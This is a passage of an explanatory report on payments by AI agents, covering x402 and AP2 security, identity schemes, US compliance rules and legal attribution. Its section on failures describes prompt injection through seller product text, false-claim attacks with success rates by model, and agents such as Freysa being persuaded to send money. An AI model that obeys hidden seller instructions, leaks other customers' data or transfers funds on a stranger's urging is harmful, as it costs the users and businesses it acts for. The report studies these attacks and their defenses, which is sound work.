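A hash in the nonce does not limit who can submit the payment. The researchers' sample of 26,653 USDC authorizations from Base covers 60 short periods between 4 May and 16 November 2026. In 98.7% of cases, the payment followed a path that any holder of the signature could have used. Most of these were ordinary EIP-3009 transfers, and the rest went through a batching contract that uses the same version.

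With Coinbase's facilitator excluded, the share was still 98.8% among the payments whose signed fields the researchers could read, so Coinbase's dominance does not explain the result. None of the payments they attributed to x402 used the receive version. The Commerce Payments Protocol, the only system in the sample known to restrict both the order and the submitter, handled 0.5%.

Someone who intercepts a signature could submit it before the facilitator does. The seller would get the money, but the facilitator's attempt would fail, and the seller might conclude that the buyer had not paid. Whoever holds the signature could also wait to submit it until just before it expires. The median authorization had 296 seconds left at the time of payment, close to the five-minute default in x402 software. About 0.6% had more than 30 days left.

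Payments that look alike are also common. The researchers examined 2,674 ordinary transfers from the first 20 seconds of each sampling period. For 40.1% of these, another payment in the same 20 seconds had the same payer, recipient and amount, and an overlapping period of validity. A seller that checks only the recipient and the amount could not tell the two apart.

These figures measure "exposure, not harm", as You and colleagues put it. They did not observe anyone jumping ahead of a facilitator or using one payment for two orders. An attacker would need a copy of the signature before the payment settles, because the contract rejects a used nonce. Sellers that keep track of nonces can already tell identical payments apart. The sample covers only USDC on Base, so the 98.7% may not hold for other blockchains.

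### MandateLock

The receive version of EIP-3009 would stop strangers from submitting a payment, but it doesn't suit x402 because it requires the recipient to call the USDC contract. A seller with an ordinary blockchain address would have to submit every payment and pay the network fee itself, which facilitators now do. For a facilitator to submit the payment instead, the recipient named in the signed authorization would have to be a contract that can call USDC and pass the money on to the seller.

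MandateLock is a small contract that does this. For the shipping report, the wallet signs a payment of 5 USDC to the lock, using the hash of the mandate as the nonce. The facilitator sends the lock the signature and the full terms. The lock checks the token, the time and the identity of the facilitator, then recomputes the hash from the terms. If someone has changed the order number, the hash no longer matches the signed nonce, and the USDC contract rejects the payment. Otherwise the lock receives 5 USDC, confirms the amount and forwards it to the research service. This all happens in one transaction, so no money moves if any step fails.

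In a separate test of 12,000 attempts, the lock rejected all 10,800 in which the researchers had altered the mandate. Of the 1,200 unaltered ones, it accepted only the 233 that came from a permitted submitter at a permitted time. Signatures from two existing signing programs also worked, so the design does not need a new signature format.

The extra steps raise the use of gas, the unit of computation that determines the network fee, by 25% over a plain receive payment. At November 2026 prices, the fee is about $0.00090 for a payment through MandateLock, compared with $0.00072 for an ordinary x402 transfer. The MandateLock fee is about 0.02% of the price of a $5 report. But for the median payment of $0.0055, using MandateLock raises the fee from 13% of the price to 16%. The Commerce Payments Protocol costs more, at $0.00138, but it supports refunds and delayed collection, which MandateLock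 lacks.

The researchers prove that the lock enforces the mandate exactly, provided that several assumptions hold. The most demanding is that the signer, the software that turns the mandate into a payment signature, shows the mandate to the user, signs only what the user approved and computes the hash correctly. In AP2, the credential provider would be the signer. But many agents can use their wallet's key without asking anyone. If manipulated, such an agent could write, hash and sign its own mandate, and the lock would process the payment as usual.

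The proof also assumes that USDC keeps its current rules, which Circle can change. It applies only to single payments of an exact amount, so it does not cover a mandate with a monthly budget. It does not address whether the seller delivers the report.

### Why the seller disappears from the wallet screen

When a wallet asks for approval, it shows the fields it is about to sign. In a direct payment, the "to" field contains the seller's address. With MandateLock, it contains the lock's address, whichever seller the user is paying. The seller and the order are inside the hash, where nobody can read them.

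You et al. tested this with MetaMask, a widely used wallet. The screen showed the seller's address for a direct payment, but showed the lock's address when the same purchase went through the lock. When they changed only the order, only the nonce, a long number, changed on the screen. A person would have to approve that number and an unfamiliar contract, and couldn't tell from the screen if a dishonest program had swapped the seller.

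Permit2 can name the seller and still close all nine classes, but the payer has to leave an allowance in place, which phishing attacks exploit. A seller can also run its own receiving contract, which keeps its address in the "to" field. The researchers suggest that wallets accept the mandate along with the signing request. The wallet would compute the hash itself, check that it matches the nonce, and then display the seller, amount, order and facilitator.

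## How can a paying agent be traced to a responsible person or company?

A signed mandate or stablecoin payment identifies the key that signed it. To hold someone responsible, a seller or a court has to trace that key to a person or company. When an agent books the $280 hotel room, the hotel might want to know which software sent the request, which company runs it and who it is acting for. An identity system can establish one of these facts without the others. For example, a hotel could recognize a well-known company's shopping agent without knowing which of the company's users wanted the room.

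| Scheme | Which software? | Which company runs it? | For whom does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth, a draft standard for signed web requests | The holder of a key published at a web address | At most, the owner of a domain name | Not covered |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent with a key in Visa's directory | Visa knows whom it approved | The seller may learn whether it already has this customer |
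| Mastercard Agent Pay | A registered agent | Mastercard knows whom it registered | The card token leads to an account |
| KYAPay, a "know your agent" credential | A field in the credential | A field in the credential | A verified principal |
| ERC-8004, a public blockchain registry | A registry number | Whatever the registrant declares | Not covered |

### Signed web requests

Websites usually recognize automated visitors by their IP address or by the name their software gives. Anyone can fake the name, and companies that rent cloud servers often use addresses that belong to someone else.

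Under Web Bot Auth, the agent provider publishes a public key at a web address and signs each request with the matching private key. The request includes the signature, its expiry time and the address where the receiving server can find the key. The server can recognize the agent by that address on later visits, even if the provider has changed its keys.

According to the current draft of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at a given address signed the message. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. If the key is in a location that the standard reserves on each domain, the domain's owner vouches for the key. The protocol is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognize them, and it is not designed to stop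 a dishonest operator from abandoning one address and setting up another.

The signature must cover the website's domain name, but it need not cover the page or the contents of an order. Anyone who copies a signature that leaves these out can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, the standards body developing the draft, intends it to authenticate agents but not the people behind them, according to the working group's charter in *Web Bot Auth*. The charter also excludes HTTP APIs, which are web services meant for programs, so the standard is not designed for purchases from them, such as the half-cent weather forecast in the x402 example. The group had planned to submit its specification for approval in April 2026, but it was still a working draft in September.

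### Agents registered with a card network

Visa and Mastercard add a registration step to Web Bot Auth. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, explains the design, which Cloudflare worked on with both networks. An agent registers with a network, which lists the agent's public key in its own directory. When the agent visits a shop, it signs its requests and includes a one-time nonce and a tag showing whether it is browsing or paying. Cloudflare can check all this for the seller and rejects any nonce it has seen recently, so a copied signature is of little use.

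Visa vets agents before giving them keys, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. An approved agent can also send what Visa calls consumer recognition data, which shows whether the customer has an account with the seller or has dealt with it before. The hotel could use this to recognize a returning guest, but it would learn little about a new one.

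According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, checking the signature ensures that a request is "authentic, unaltered, and comes from a trustworthy source". Whether the source is trustworthy depends on how well Visa examined the agent and whether it removes agents that later misbehave, so the signature alone can't establish it.

Mastercard also ties the agent's identity to the payment. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025) describes how Mastercard verifies an agent and then lets it pay with "agentic tokens", card tokens that also mark the buyer as an agent. The tokens fit into the card fields of an ordinary checkout page, so a merchant such as a hotel needs no new software. *The Next AI Frontier*, a comparison of the schemes by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, adds that each token links a particular agent to a consumer's account and to the permissions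 the consumer gave.

This makes a card payment fairly easy to trace. If someone disputes the hotel booking, Mastercard can match the token to a registered agent and a card account, and the issuing bank knows whose account it is. The token alone doesn't show that the account holder wanted this room. In March 2026, Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, a framework meant to show that. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes it as a single record of the consumer's identity, instructions and purchase.

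Mastercard has a separate service for payments between programs, called Agent Pay for Machines. A business sets a spending limit, which a blockchain program records, and funds the agent from a card, a stablecoin wallet or a credit line. The agent pays with vouchers that sellers submit in bulk. Mastercard issues the agents' credentials and guarantees settlement, so a seller can rely on Mastercard for payment without first identifying the buyer.

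### "Know your agent" credentials

Banks call their identity checks "know your customer", and some technology companies now propose a "know your agent" equivalent. *KYAPay Token* (Agarwal and Jones, 2026), a proposal from the payments company Skyfire, has the most explicit design. The token has separate fields for the agent, the platform that hosts it and the principal, which is the person or company behind the agent. An issuer checks the principal's identity and signs the token. The agent attaches the token to its request, and the recipient verifies the issuer's signature.

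KYAPay does not allow anonymous payment, so an issuer must verify a buyer before providing a payment token. Information about the agent itself is less dependable. Agarwal and Jones warn that its reliability "varies dramatically" across kinds of agent, and some agents exist only for a single request.

Anyone who copies a KYAPay token can present it until it expires, but only to the site it was issued for. In *Using KYAPay Tokens*, Agarwal, Jones and Thumma (2026) plan to fix this by adding the agent's public key to the token and having the agent sign each request. The signature would prove that the sender holds the key, and the token would show whose key it is.

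The token could help a court find the principal or the platform's operator, but it does not settle which of them is liable.

Both KYAPay documents are proposals, not adopted standards. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* announces a competing framework, which the identity company Vouched donated to the foundation in March 2026. If sellers trust different issuers, an agent may need several credentials.

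### The ERC-8004 registry

ERC-8004 is a set of public registries that launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and on other blockchains soon after. Anyone can register an agent without going through an issuer and receive a numbered token that represents it. The token links to a file in which the registrant describes the agent and its services.

The registry also lists a wallet where the agent receives payments. To change it, the owner must provide a signature from the new wallet, which proves control of the wallet but does not reveal who controls it. The owner can also transfer the agent's identity to someone else. A second registry lets any address rate an agent, except addresses belonging to the agent's registered owner or operator. A third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, had no confirmed launch on the main blockchains by May 2026.

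*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, the June 2026 study of these registries, covers Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch until 13 May. The researchers collected all 173,473 registrations and 155,300 ratings, downloaded the linked files and compared them with x402 payments.

| Finding | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
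| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

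Across the three blockchains, only about 7% of registrations had both a valid file and a declared service. Many of the others were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file, and 446 bulk transactions created almost half of the registrations.

The address that registers an agent may not belong to its operator. An account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses. Someone with a complaint about one of the transferred agents would have to follow the transfer, only to find another address without a name.

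The ratings are even less informative. The contract accepts almost any number as a rating and can return a plain average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating can move the average to any target τ:

new rating = (n + 1)τ − nm

If an agent has ten ratings that average 50, one rating of 490 raises the average to 90. Capping ratings at 100 would block that rating, but 40 ratings of 100 would also raise the average to 90, and they would cost about 11 cents on Base. Ratings can lower an average just as easily. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

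To find fake reviewers, the researchers traced which address first sent money to each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers with a common source. As with the x402 wallets, a common source does not prove coordination, but reviewers in the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, giving similar scores with the same labels, which looks like automation. In a separate test that didn't depend on funding, only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had sent even one USDC transfer of the signed kind that x402 uses, so most had probably never bought anything through x402.

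Little money was at stake. Among agents on Base whose x402 income the researchers could identify, the median agent had received $0.70. The researchers did not test whether false ratings caused anyone to lose money.

ERC-8004's specification warns against using unfiltered averages of ratings and leaves outside services to judge the reviewers. Researchers found that these services did not yet exist. They recommend tying each rating to a real payment or task, and limiting the influence of each person or company rather than each address. Applying that limit reliably would require a way to tell which addresses belong to the same person or company, which an open registry does not provide.

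### From a blockchain address to a name

Anyone can generate a private key on a laptop and derive a blockchain address from it without opening an account. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* contrasts this with regulated finance, where an agent cannot deal with an institution until someone has opened an account, passed identity checks and settled who is liable.

A payment can be linked to a name when it passes through a company that knows who its customers are. An exchange checks the people who buy USDC with dollars. Circle checks the businesses that buy USDC from it directly, but not everyone who receives the tokens later. A company that hosts wallets usually knows who opened each one. A facilitator can process a payment with only two addresses and a signature, although Circle's also screens both parties.

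Suppose the user bought 500 USDC on an exchange and sent it to the agent's wallet, which then paid the hotel 280 USDC. The hotel may be able to see that the money came from the exchange. Only the exchange can match the withdrawal to a customer, and it would normally give that customer's name to the authorities but not to a hotel with a complaint.

Tracing takes an extra step if a platform fills thousands of agents' wallets from one treasury. The exchange's records then lead to the platform, and only the platform knows which customer's agent made the booking. If the user earned the USDC instead of buying it, there may be no exchange record of the user.

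### Who must check identities in the United States?

US federal law requires money transmitters to identify their customers. The customer is the person or company that uses the service, not the AI agent. A money transmitter is, broadly, a business that accepts money or a substitute for it from one person and sends it to another person or place. It must register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, and run an anti-money-laundering program that includes identity checks and reports of suspicious activity. Most states also require a license.

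Under FinCEN's 2019 guidance on virtual currency, whether someone is a money transmitter depends largely on who controls the money. Exchanges and companies that host customers' wallets are generally money transmitters. A user who pays for a hotel room from their own wallet is not, and neither is a developer who only supplies wallet software.

An agent provider could count as a transmitter or not, depending on who controls the private key. It resembles a software supplier if the user keeps the key, but a hosted wallet if the provider holds the key and can move the money without the user. The guidance also covers wallets that need two signatures, where a provider that can only add the second has a good argument that it is not a transmitter.

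Facilitators are the least certain case. Federal rules exempt some communication and network services, and an x402 facilitator looks more like a messenger because it never holds the money and cannot redirect it. But the guidance is older than x402, so this argument relies on analogy. It is weaker for a service that takes deposits from buyers and pays sellers later in batches. The position of stablecoin issuers is clearer because the GENIUS Act, the 2025 federal stablecoin law, treats licensed issuers as financial institutions with their own anti-money-laundering duties.

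The travel rule requires financial institutions to pass on the payer's name, address and account number with a transfer. In the United States it applies to transfers of $3,000 or more, far above the $280 room or a typical x402 payment. It also applies only if there is an institution on the paying side. If an agent pays a seller directly from a wallet that its user controls, and the facilitator is not a money transmitter, nobody has to send these details. Even when the rule applies, it does not require institutions to identify the AI agent that started the payment.

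The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control prohibits people and companies in the United States from dealing with those on its sanctions list, however small the payment. A company can owe a civil penalty even if it did not know whom it was paying. An agent that buys half-cent forecasts from a sanctioned seller could therefore put its principal in violation.

The sanctions list includes some blockchain addresses, which software can check before a payment. But a sanctioned person can create a new address in seconds, so a clean result shows only that the address is not on the list. Checking names works better, but only if someone involved in the payment knows the name.

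### Building the checks into the payment

A stablecoin payment settles too quickly for a compliance officer to review it first. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* proposes putting compliance checks in the programs that move the money. Kenneth See of the Monetary Authority of Singapore and Xue Wen Tan of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

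The system has a buyer's agent, a seller's agent and a compliance agent. The buyer's agent signs a payment authorization, as in x402. The compliance agent submits it to a smart contract called a policy wrapper, which runs separate checks for sanctions and for the source of the buyer's funds. The result is pass, fail or pending, and the system records it on the blockchain with the transaction. The language models can propose and negotiate, but ordinary code controls whether the payment goes through.

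See and Tan demonstrate two payments. The first passes both checks and settles at once. The second exceeds the limit above which the buyer has to show where the money came from, so the result is pending and no money moves. The compliance agent then suggests splitting the payment. One part settles immediately, and the rest goes into escrow until the buyer attests to the source of the funds.

The demonstrations show that the parts can work together. See and Tan report no measurements of speed, cost or wrong decisions, and they did not test the system against an attacker. Neither demonstration includes a payment that fails the sanctions check.

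The design also depends on information from outside the blockchain. A contract can confirm that an attestation exists, but somebody has to make sure it is true. Splitting payments is also a common way to avoid checks that apply above a certain amount. Here the second part stays locked until the evidence arrives, but by then the seller already has the first part. The wrapper checks only the payments that go through it, so an agent with unrestricted use of its wallet's key could sign an ordinary USDC transfer instead, unless the wallet or the token contract blocks it.

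### Traceability and privacy

Making every payment traceable to a person would make it easy to track that person across websites. Meunier and Major therefore advise against giving individuals their own signing keys and prefer keys for a company or a role. Agarwal and Jones identify the principal but require a different identifier at each site, so two hotels cannot compare records to find a shared guest. The issuer can still connect these identifiers and, because each token is for a particular site, could list the sites where someone's agents shop.

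Payments on a blockchain are public but don't name the payer. Once a seller or a data leak links a name to a wallet, anyone can connect that person to the wallet's whole history. Agents make that history more revealing because they can pay for information one request at a time. A series of half-cent payments to a medical database, a debt adviser and a job board could expose more than a monthly card bill. See and Tan worry that informal compliance checks encourage people to hand over too much identity data, but their system links the buyer's attestation to an identity on the blockchain. How well it protects privacy depends on what that public record contains.

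Sellers often don't need a name. A weather service needs payment and a way to block abusive software, and a signature from the agent provider can be enough for that. A hotel will ask for the guest's name anyway. For purchases in between, the card system offers a reasonable compromise. The bank knows the customer, the seller receives a token, and investigators can ask the bank for the name. A hosted stablecoin wallet could work the same way, with the hosting company in the bank's role. A wallet that the user controls has no such company, so the seller would have to ask for a credential or accept that it may never learn who paid.

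## What goes wrong when agents pay?

Most evidence about these failures comes from controlled tests. Researchers have shown misleading product pages to shopping agents and sent faulty payments to x402 services. The tests cover manipulated agents and software errors well, but stolen credentials and dishonest sellers only thinly. Public accounts of real losses are rare, and the best-known ones involve crypto bots rather than shopping agents.

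### Manipulating a shopping agent

A shopping agent reads product descriptions written by sellers, who can put anything in them. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, asked an AP2 agent built on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash for outdoor basketball shoes and hid an instruction in one product's description to rank that product first. The agent ranked it first in all 10 trials, and in 6 of them this choice clearly conflicted with what the user wanted. In 10 trials without the hidden instruction, the agent never put an irrelevant product first. The researchers also posed as a dishonest user who wanted another customer's account data, and the agent disclosed it in 2 of 10 trials. They suggest filtering the text that agents read and checking data requests outside the model, but tested neither defense.

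Ten trials of a single shopping request are a small sample. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran a larger study on the sample software that Google publishes with AP2 v0.2, described in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. In their study, an honest user's agent deals with a dishonest seller.

| Effect of the seller's text | Model | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up another customer's payment method | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
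| The agent changes the cart, for example by adding an item or raising a price | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| The agent chooses a more expensive product because of a false claim | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

The first two attacks contain an instruction, which a well-trained model can learn to ignore. The third contains only a claim, such as that the cheaper product has been discontinued, and the agent draws its own conclusion. In the hotel example, a false claim that the refundable rooms had sold out might lead the agent to book the $280 room.

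These rates are high partly because the researchers kept improving the wording of their attacks. The first version of the lookup attack worked in 32% of trials, and the first version of the cart attack in 14%. The results show what a persistent attacker can achieve against an undefended agent, not how often agents fail in ordinary shopping. The lookup attack exposed only a label for the card, such as its brand and last four digits, not a number a thief could use to buy things. Google accepted it as a bug of moderate severity.

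Louck and colleagues also tested a false claim on Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant read the same sentence on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It did not recommend that product in any of the 12 trials where the page lacked the sentence.

### How well do the defenses work?

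Louck and colleagues propose a set of checks called A-VIP. One check ties each payment lookup to the user's login session, so the agent cannot look up another customer's card. Others compare the cart with the products and prices shown to the agent. These checks blocked the first two attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchases. But they accepted all 68 carts that resulted from successful false claims, because each cart contained a real product at its listed price.

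For those cases, A-VIP finds the cheapest product that meets the request and prompts the user to confirm anything more expensive. It prompted for confirmation on all 68 carts. It also did so for all 16 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product where the user had set no budget, but for none of the eight where the user had set one.

A-VIP treats a budget as permission to spend up to that amount. The researchers write that a budget removes unnecessary questions without reducing the protection, but this seems true only if the more expensive product exceeds the budget. If the user allows $300, a false claim could lead the agent to book a $280 room instead of a $180 one without triggering a question.

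AP2's own limits stop some attacks too. The researchers applied two of them to the results of successful attacks on 27 models. A list of permitted sellers blocked all 634 payments redirected to someone else, and a price ceiling blocked all 534 inflated prices. The ceiling let through all 597 unrequested extras because they did not change the total. These limits have to be filled in, and Google's sample agent for users who are present leaves them empty.

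### Weak points elsewhere in AP2

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, looked for weaknesses across all of AP2 v0.2. They list 48 threats and rate eight as high risk in at least one of five ways of deploying the protocol. No complete public deployment existed, so they built their own and demonstrated five attacks that cover all eight high-risk threats. They give no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but not how reliably they work.

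In one demonstration, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. The seller claims that the purchase needs a higher limit, and the agent drafts a mandate that allows it to spend up to $80 with any seller. A check in the agent's software should warn the user, but a careless update has weakened it. The user approves the mandate, and the seller charges $80 with all the signatures valid.

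Two other demonstrations involve stolen payment details. In the first, a platform that serves many sellers gives a seller a payment token belonging to a rival's customer. In the second, a thief with a stolen card number runs their own agent, which falsely reports that the cardholder has passed an extra identity check. The payment companies trust the report and skip the check.

The researchers propose a fix for each attack, such as labelling every stored token with the seller it belongs to and accepting risk information only if an approved source has signed it. They also built a scanner, partly based on GPT-5.5, that searches AP2 software for these weaknesses. It found between 50% and 100% of the relevant threats in the four deployment types they tested, but each type had only two to six threats, all in the researchers' own system.

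### Buying from other agents

An agent can also choose badly when nobody is attacking it. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market at Microsoft in which customers' agents buy from agents that represent restaurants and contractors. The agents search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. The best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers when the search tool gave them ideal results, but they did much worse as the market grew.

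All the models strongly favored the first offer they received, so replying fast gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. An agent can buy this way without exceeding any limit in its mandate, which makes this a clear example of misjudgment within limits. But the customers and businesses were invented, and the experiment does not show how much real customers would lose.

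False claims also sway agents in markets like this. Louck and colleagues tested CoralOS, a system in which a coordinator chooses among sellers' agents. The coordinator's choice changed in 29 of 30 trials with one added sentence, and in none of 30 without it. On Fetch.ai's uAgents, the sentence changed the choice in all 30 trials. Neither system uses AP2, so the weakness comes from letting a model choose based on sellers' text.

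### Do the results apply to newer models?

*Whispers of Wealth* tested one older model, and its percentages say little about the models of late 2026. Louck and colleagues' study from September 2026 is more useful because it tested the false-claim attack on several generations:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 50.0% |
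| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

Google's newer models were no more resistant to the attack than its older ones, and its larger models were not reliably safer than its small ones. Claude Opus 5 almost always resisted, by checking the claim with the seller, declining to recommend the unfamiliar product or suggesting a third option. In a related test, the attack worked on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in only one of 32 scenarios.

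Models can therefore learn to resist this attack, but a recent model has not necessarily done so. The study predates the models released in October and November 2026. An attacker could also adapt the wording to a new model, as the researchers did with the old ones. An agent provider may also choose a cheap model over the best one available. AP2's sample agents, for example, use the Flash-Lite line.

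The Microsoft experiment is good evidence that agents can favor the first offer, but it is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence of how strongly current models do so.

### Getting services without paying

The x402 studies mostly test payment software, so giving the agent a better model would not fix the flaws they found. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Coinbase's official software, its facilitator and an AI service running on Thirdweb's software.

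| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use a payment for one resource to get another at the same price | 100 rounds | Worked every time |
| Send the same payment with 20 requests at once | 50 rounds | The seller delivered twice in 6% of rounds |
| Send many requests against one small spending allowance | 50 requests | The seller served all 50 and collected payment for 4 |
| Send requests faster than the facilitator can settle them | 50 requests | The seller served all 50 and collected payment for 5 |

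In the first test, none of Coinbase's four official developer kits reliably checked which resource a payment was for, which confirms the problem of two orders at the same price. In Coinbase's public registry, 38% of the hosts had several resources at the same price, one of the conditions for the attack.

The other attacks work because the seller delivers before the payment settles. A weather service can avoid this by waiting for settlement, but an AI service that charges by length can't calculate the final price until the answer is complete, and by then it may have already sent most of the text.

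Ling and colleagues, like You and colleagues, propose fixing the first flaw with a hash that ties each payment to one request. For the other flaws, they combine a usage cap, prices that allow for hidden computing costs, and settlement at intervals while the seller is still sending the answer. None of 500 attacks succeeded against this combination, so the true success rate is probably below about 0.6%. The defense added 28 milliseconds to a typical request and raised the gas used for settlement by 29.5%.

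Many AI models do hidden reasoning that the seller pays for but the buyer never sees, which creates a pricing problem that better software cannot fully solve. Suppose the same visible answer can cost the seller either 1 cent or 9 cents, and the seller sets the price from the visible answer alone. If the price is 1 cent, an attacker can trigger the expensive reasoning and pay a ninth of its cost, but if the price is 9 cents, an honest buyer may pay nine times the cost. The best compromise is 3 cents, which is still three times the lower cost and a third of the higher one.

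More generally, the researchers prove that any price based only on the visible answer has a worst-case error of at least a factor of √(1 + Θ), where Θ is the largest ratio of hidden to visible work. In the example, Θ is 8, so the factor is 3. Their adjusted prices cut the seller's cost per reasoning request by 47% but did not remove this limit.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, tested 15 facilitators that handle 99% of x402 transactions. They wrote eight security rules, such as rejecting expired payments and reporting success only after the money has moved. They sent each facilitator valid and altered payments and compared its replies with the blockchain record. Every facilitator broke at least one rule, and the 49 violations in total led to 31 vulnerabilities.

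Some of these flaws let a buyer avoid paying the seller. Others let an attacker take the facilitator's funds or run up the network fees it pays. Wang and colleagues reported the problems to the companies, and Coinbase was among those that made changes, so the counts apply to the software before those fixes.

The researchers also examined 119 million x402-related transactions for signs of damage and found that facilitators had spent only about $5,800 on payments that failed on the blockchain. Some of those failures may have been attacks and others ordinary errors, but the data are not enough to tell them apart.

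### Paying and getting nothing

Buyers can lose money through the same delay between checking a payment and settling it. A facilitator may stop waiting and report a failure while the payment is still pending. If the blockchain then confirms it, the buyer has paid but the facilitator's records show no payment. An agent that signs a new payment after the reported failure could pay twice.

*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports attacks tested on local and public test blockchains and on live services. In some attacks, the seller provided the service without being paid, and in others the buyer paid but did not receive the service.

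Similar faults have appeared outside the laboratory. Ling and colleagues cite a developer's report that four of five simultaneous requests received the same proof of payment. The seller would bear the loss if it fulfilled all four. Another report describes a payment that timed out on Base.

AP2's first version also had problems with mandate reuse. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) describes ways to present the same mandate again or in a different context, and proposes a single-use code to prevent this. The check takes about 3.8 milliseconds. AP2 v0.2 later added its own protections against reuse.

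All of these are technical failures. They do not show how often a seller takes an agent's money and deliberately delivers nothing.

### Three real losses

Freysa was an AI agent in a public game where players paid to send it messages and tried to persuade it to release a prize. In November 2024, one player convinced it that its function for sending money was for receiving it, and the agent sent the player about $47,000 in ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The agent itself decided to make the transfer, and no login was stolen. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), 195 people had made 482 attempts. The Decoder reports that their fees, which rose from $10 to $4,500 per message, funded the prize. The other players bore the loss, but they had paid to enter a game that could be won by persuading the agent to send the money.

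AIXBT, a bot that comments on crypto markets, lost 55.5 ETH (about $106,200) on 18 March 2025. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, an attacker reportedly got into the bot's dashboard and queued two fraudulent prompts telling it to transfer the money. This was unauthorized access, because the instructions came through the operator's own control panel. The bot's maintainer also said that nobody had manipulated the agent, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). The article leaves open whether the loss was a genuine attack or a scam. The ETH came from the bot's own wallet, so the project behind it apparently bore the loss.

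A stranger on X asked Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent created by OpenAI employee Nik Pash, for 4 SOL, worth about $300, for an uncle's medical treatment. On 22 February 2026, the agent mistakenly sent its entire holding of 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens. Rabbit, in *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*, values the tokens at about $250,000, while HodlFM values them at $441,788.

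The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes the gift to a crash that erased the agent's record of its balance, after which the agent treated everything in its wallet as a recent purchase. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reports that the agent sent 1,000 times the intended number of coins. No report mentions a stolen login. A stranger's story prompted the gift, but a software error apparently determined its size. The loss came out of the agent's own wallet, and a cap on each transfer would have limited it.

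All three cases involved public bots on public blockchains, where anyone could see the transfers. A person whose agent books the wrong hotel would probably complain to the hotel or the bank, and few others would hear about it. The lack of well-documented card losses therefore doesn't mean such losses are rare.

### What would the records show?

In most of these failures, the payment would still look properly authorized. The evidence of what went wrong is usually somewhere else:

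| Failure | Would the payment look authorized? | What could reveal the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Yes, if the thief uses a valid key, token or login | Login and access records |
| Manipulated agent | Usually. An altered cart may conflict with the listing, but a false claim leaves no conflict | The seller's text as the agent read it |
| Misjudgment within limits | Yes | The user's request and the offers the agent rejected |
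| Software error | Usually, even if the payment is a duplicate or far too large | Order numbers, records of retries and the agent's saved state |
| Seller who does not deliver | Yes | Delivery records and messages with the seller |

When one payment results in two deliveries, the blockchain shows only one successful transfer. Ling and colleagues had produced double deliveries in their own tests, but they found no duplicate nonces in the public x402 records.

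AP2 keeps more evidence, but Aviv and colleagues identify several gaps. A marketplace's signature can hide which seller set the terms, and a shared payment platform may record only its own name. The parties may not record what each of them checked, and companies that are required to delete personal data could destroy evidence before a dispute.

A false product claim is especially hard to prove because the seller can change the page after the sale. The agent provider could save a copy of what the agent read, but the provider would also be a party to the dispute.

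## When does the law treat an agent's payment as its user's own act?

Under general contract law, a purchase by an AI agent usually counts as the act of the person who used the agent, even if that person never saw it. If the agent books the non-refundable hotel room, the user probably has a contract with the hotel and owes it $280. Lawyers call linking an action to a person in this way attribution, and it does not determine who finally bears the cost. Banks and card companies apply separate tests of authority, which come from payment statutes.

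### Why software cannot be a legal agent

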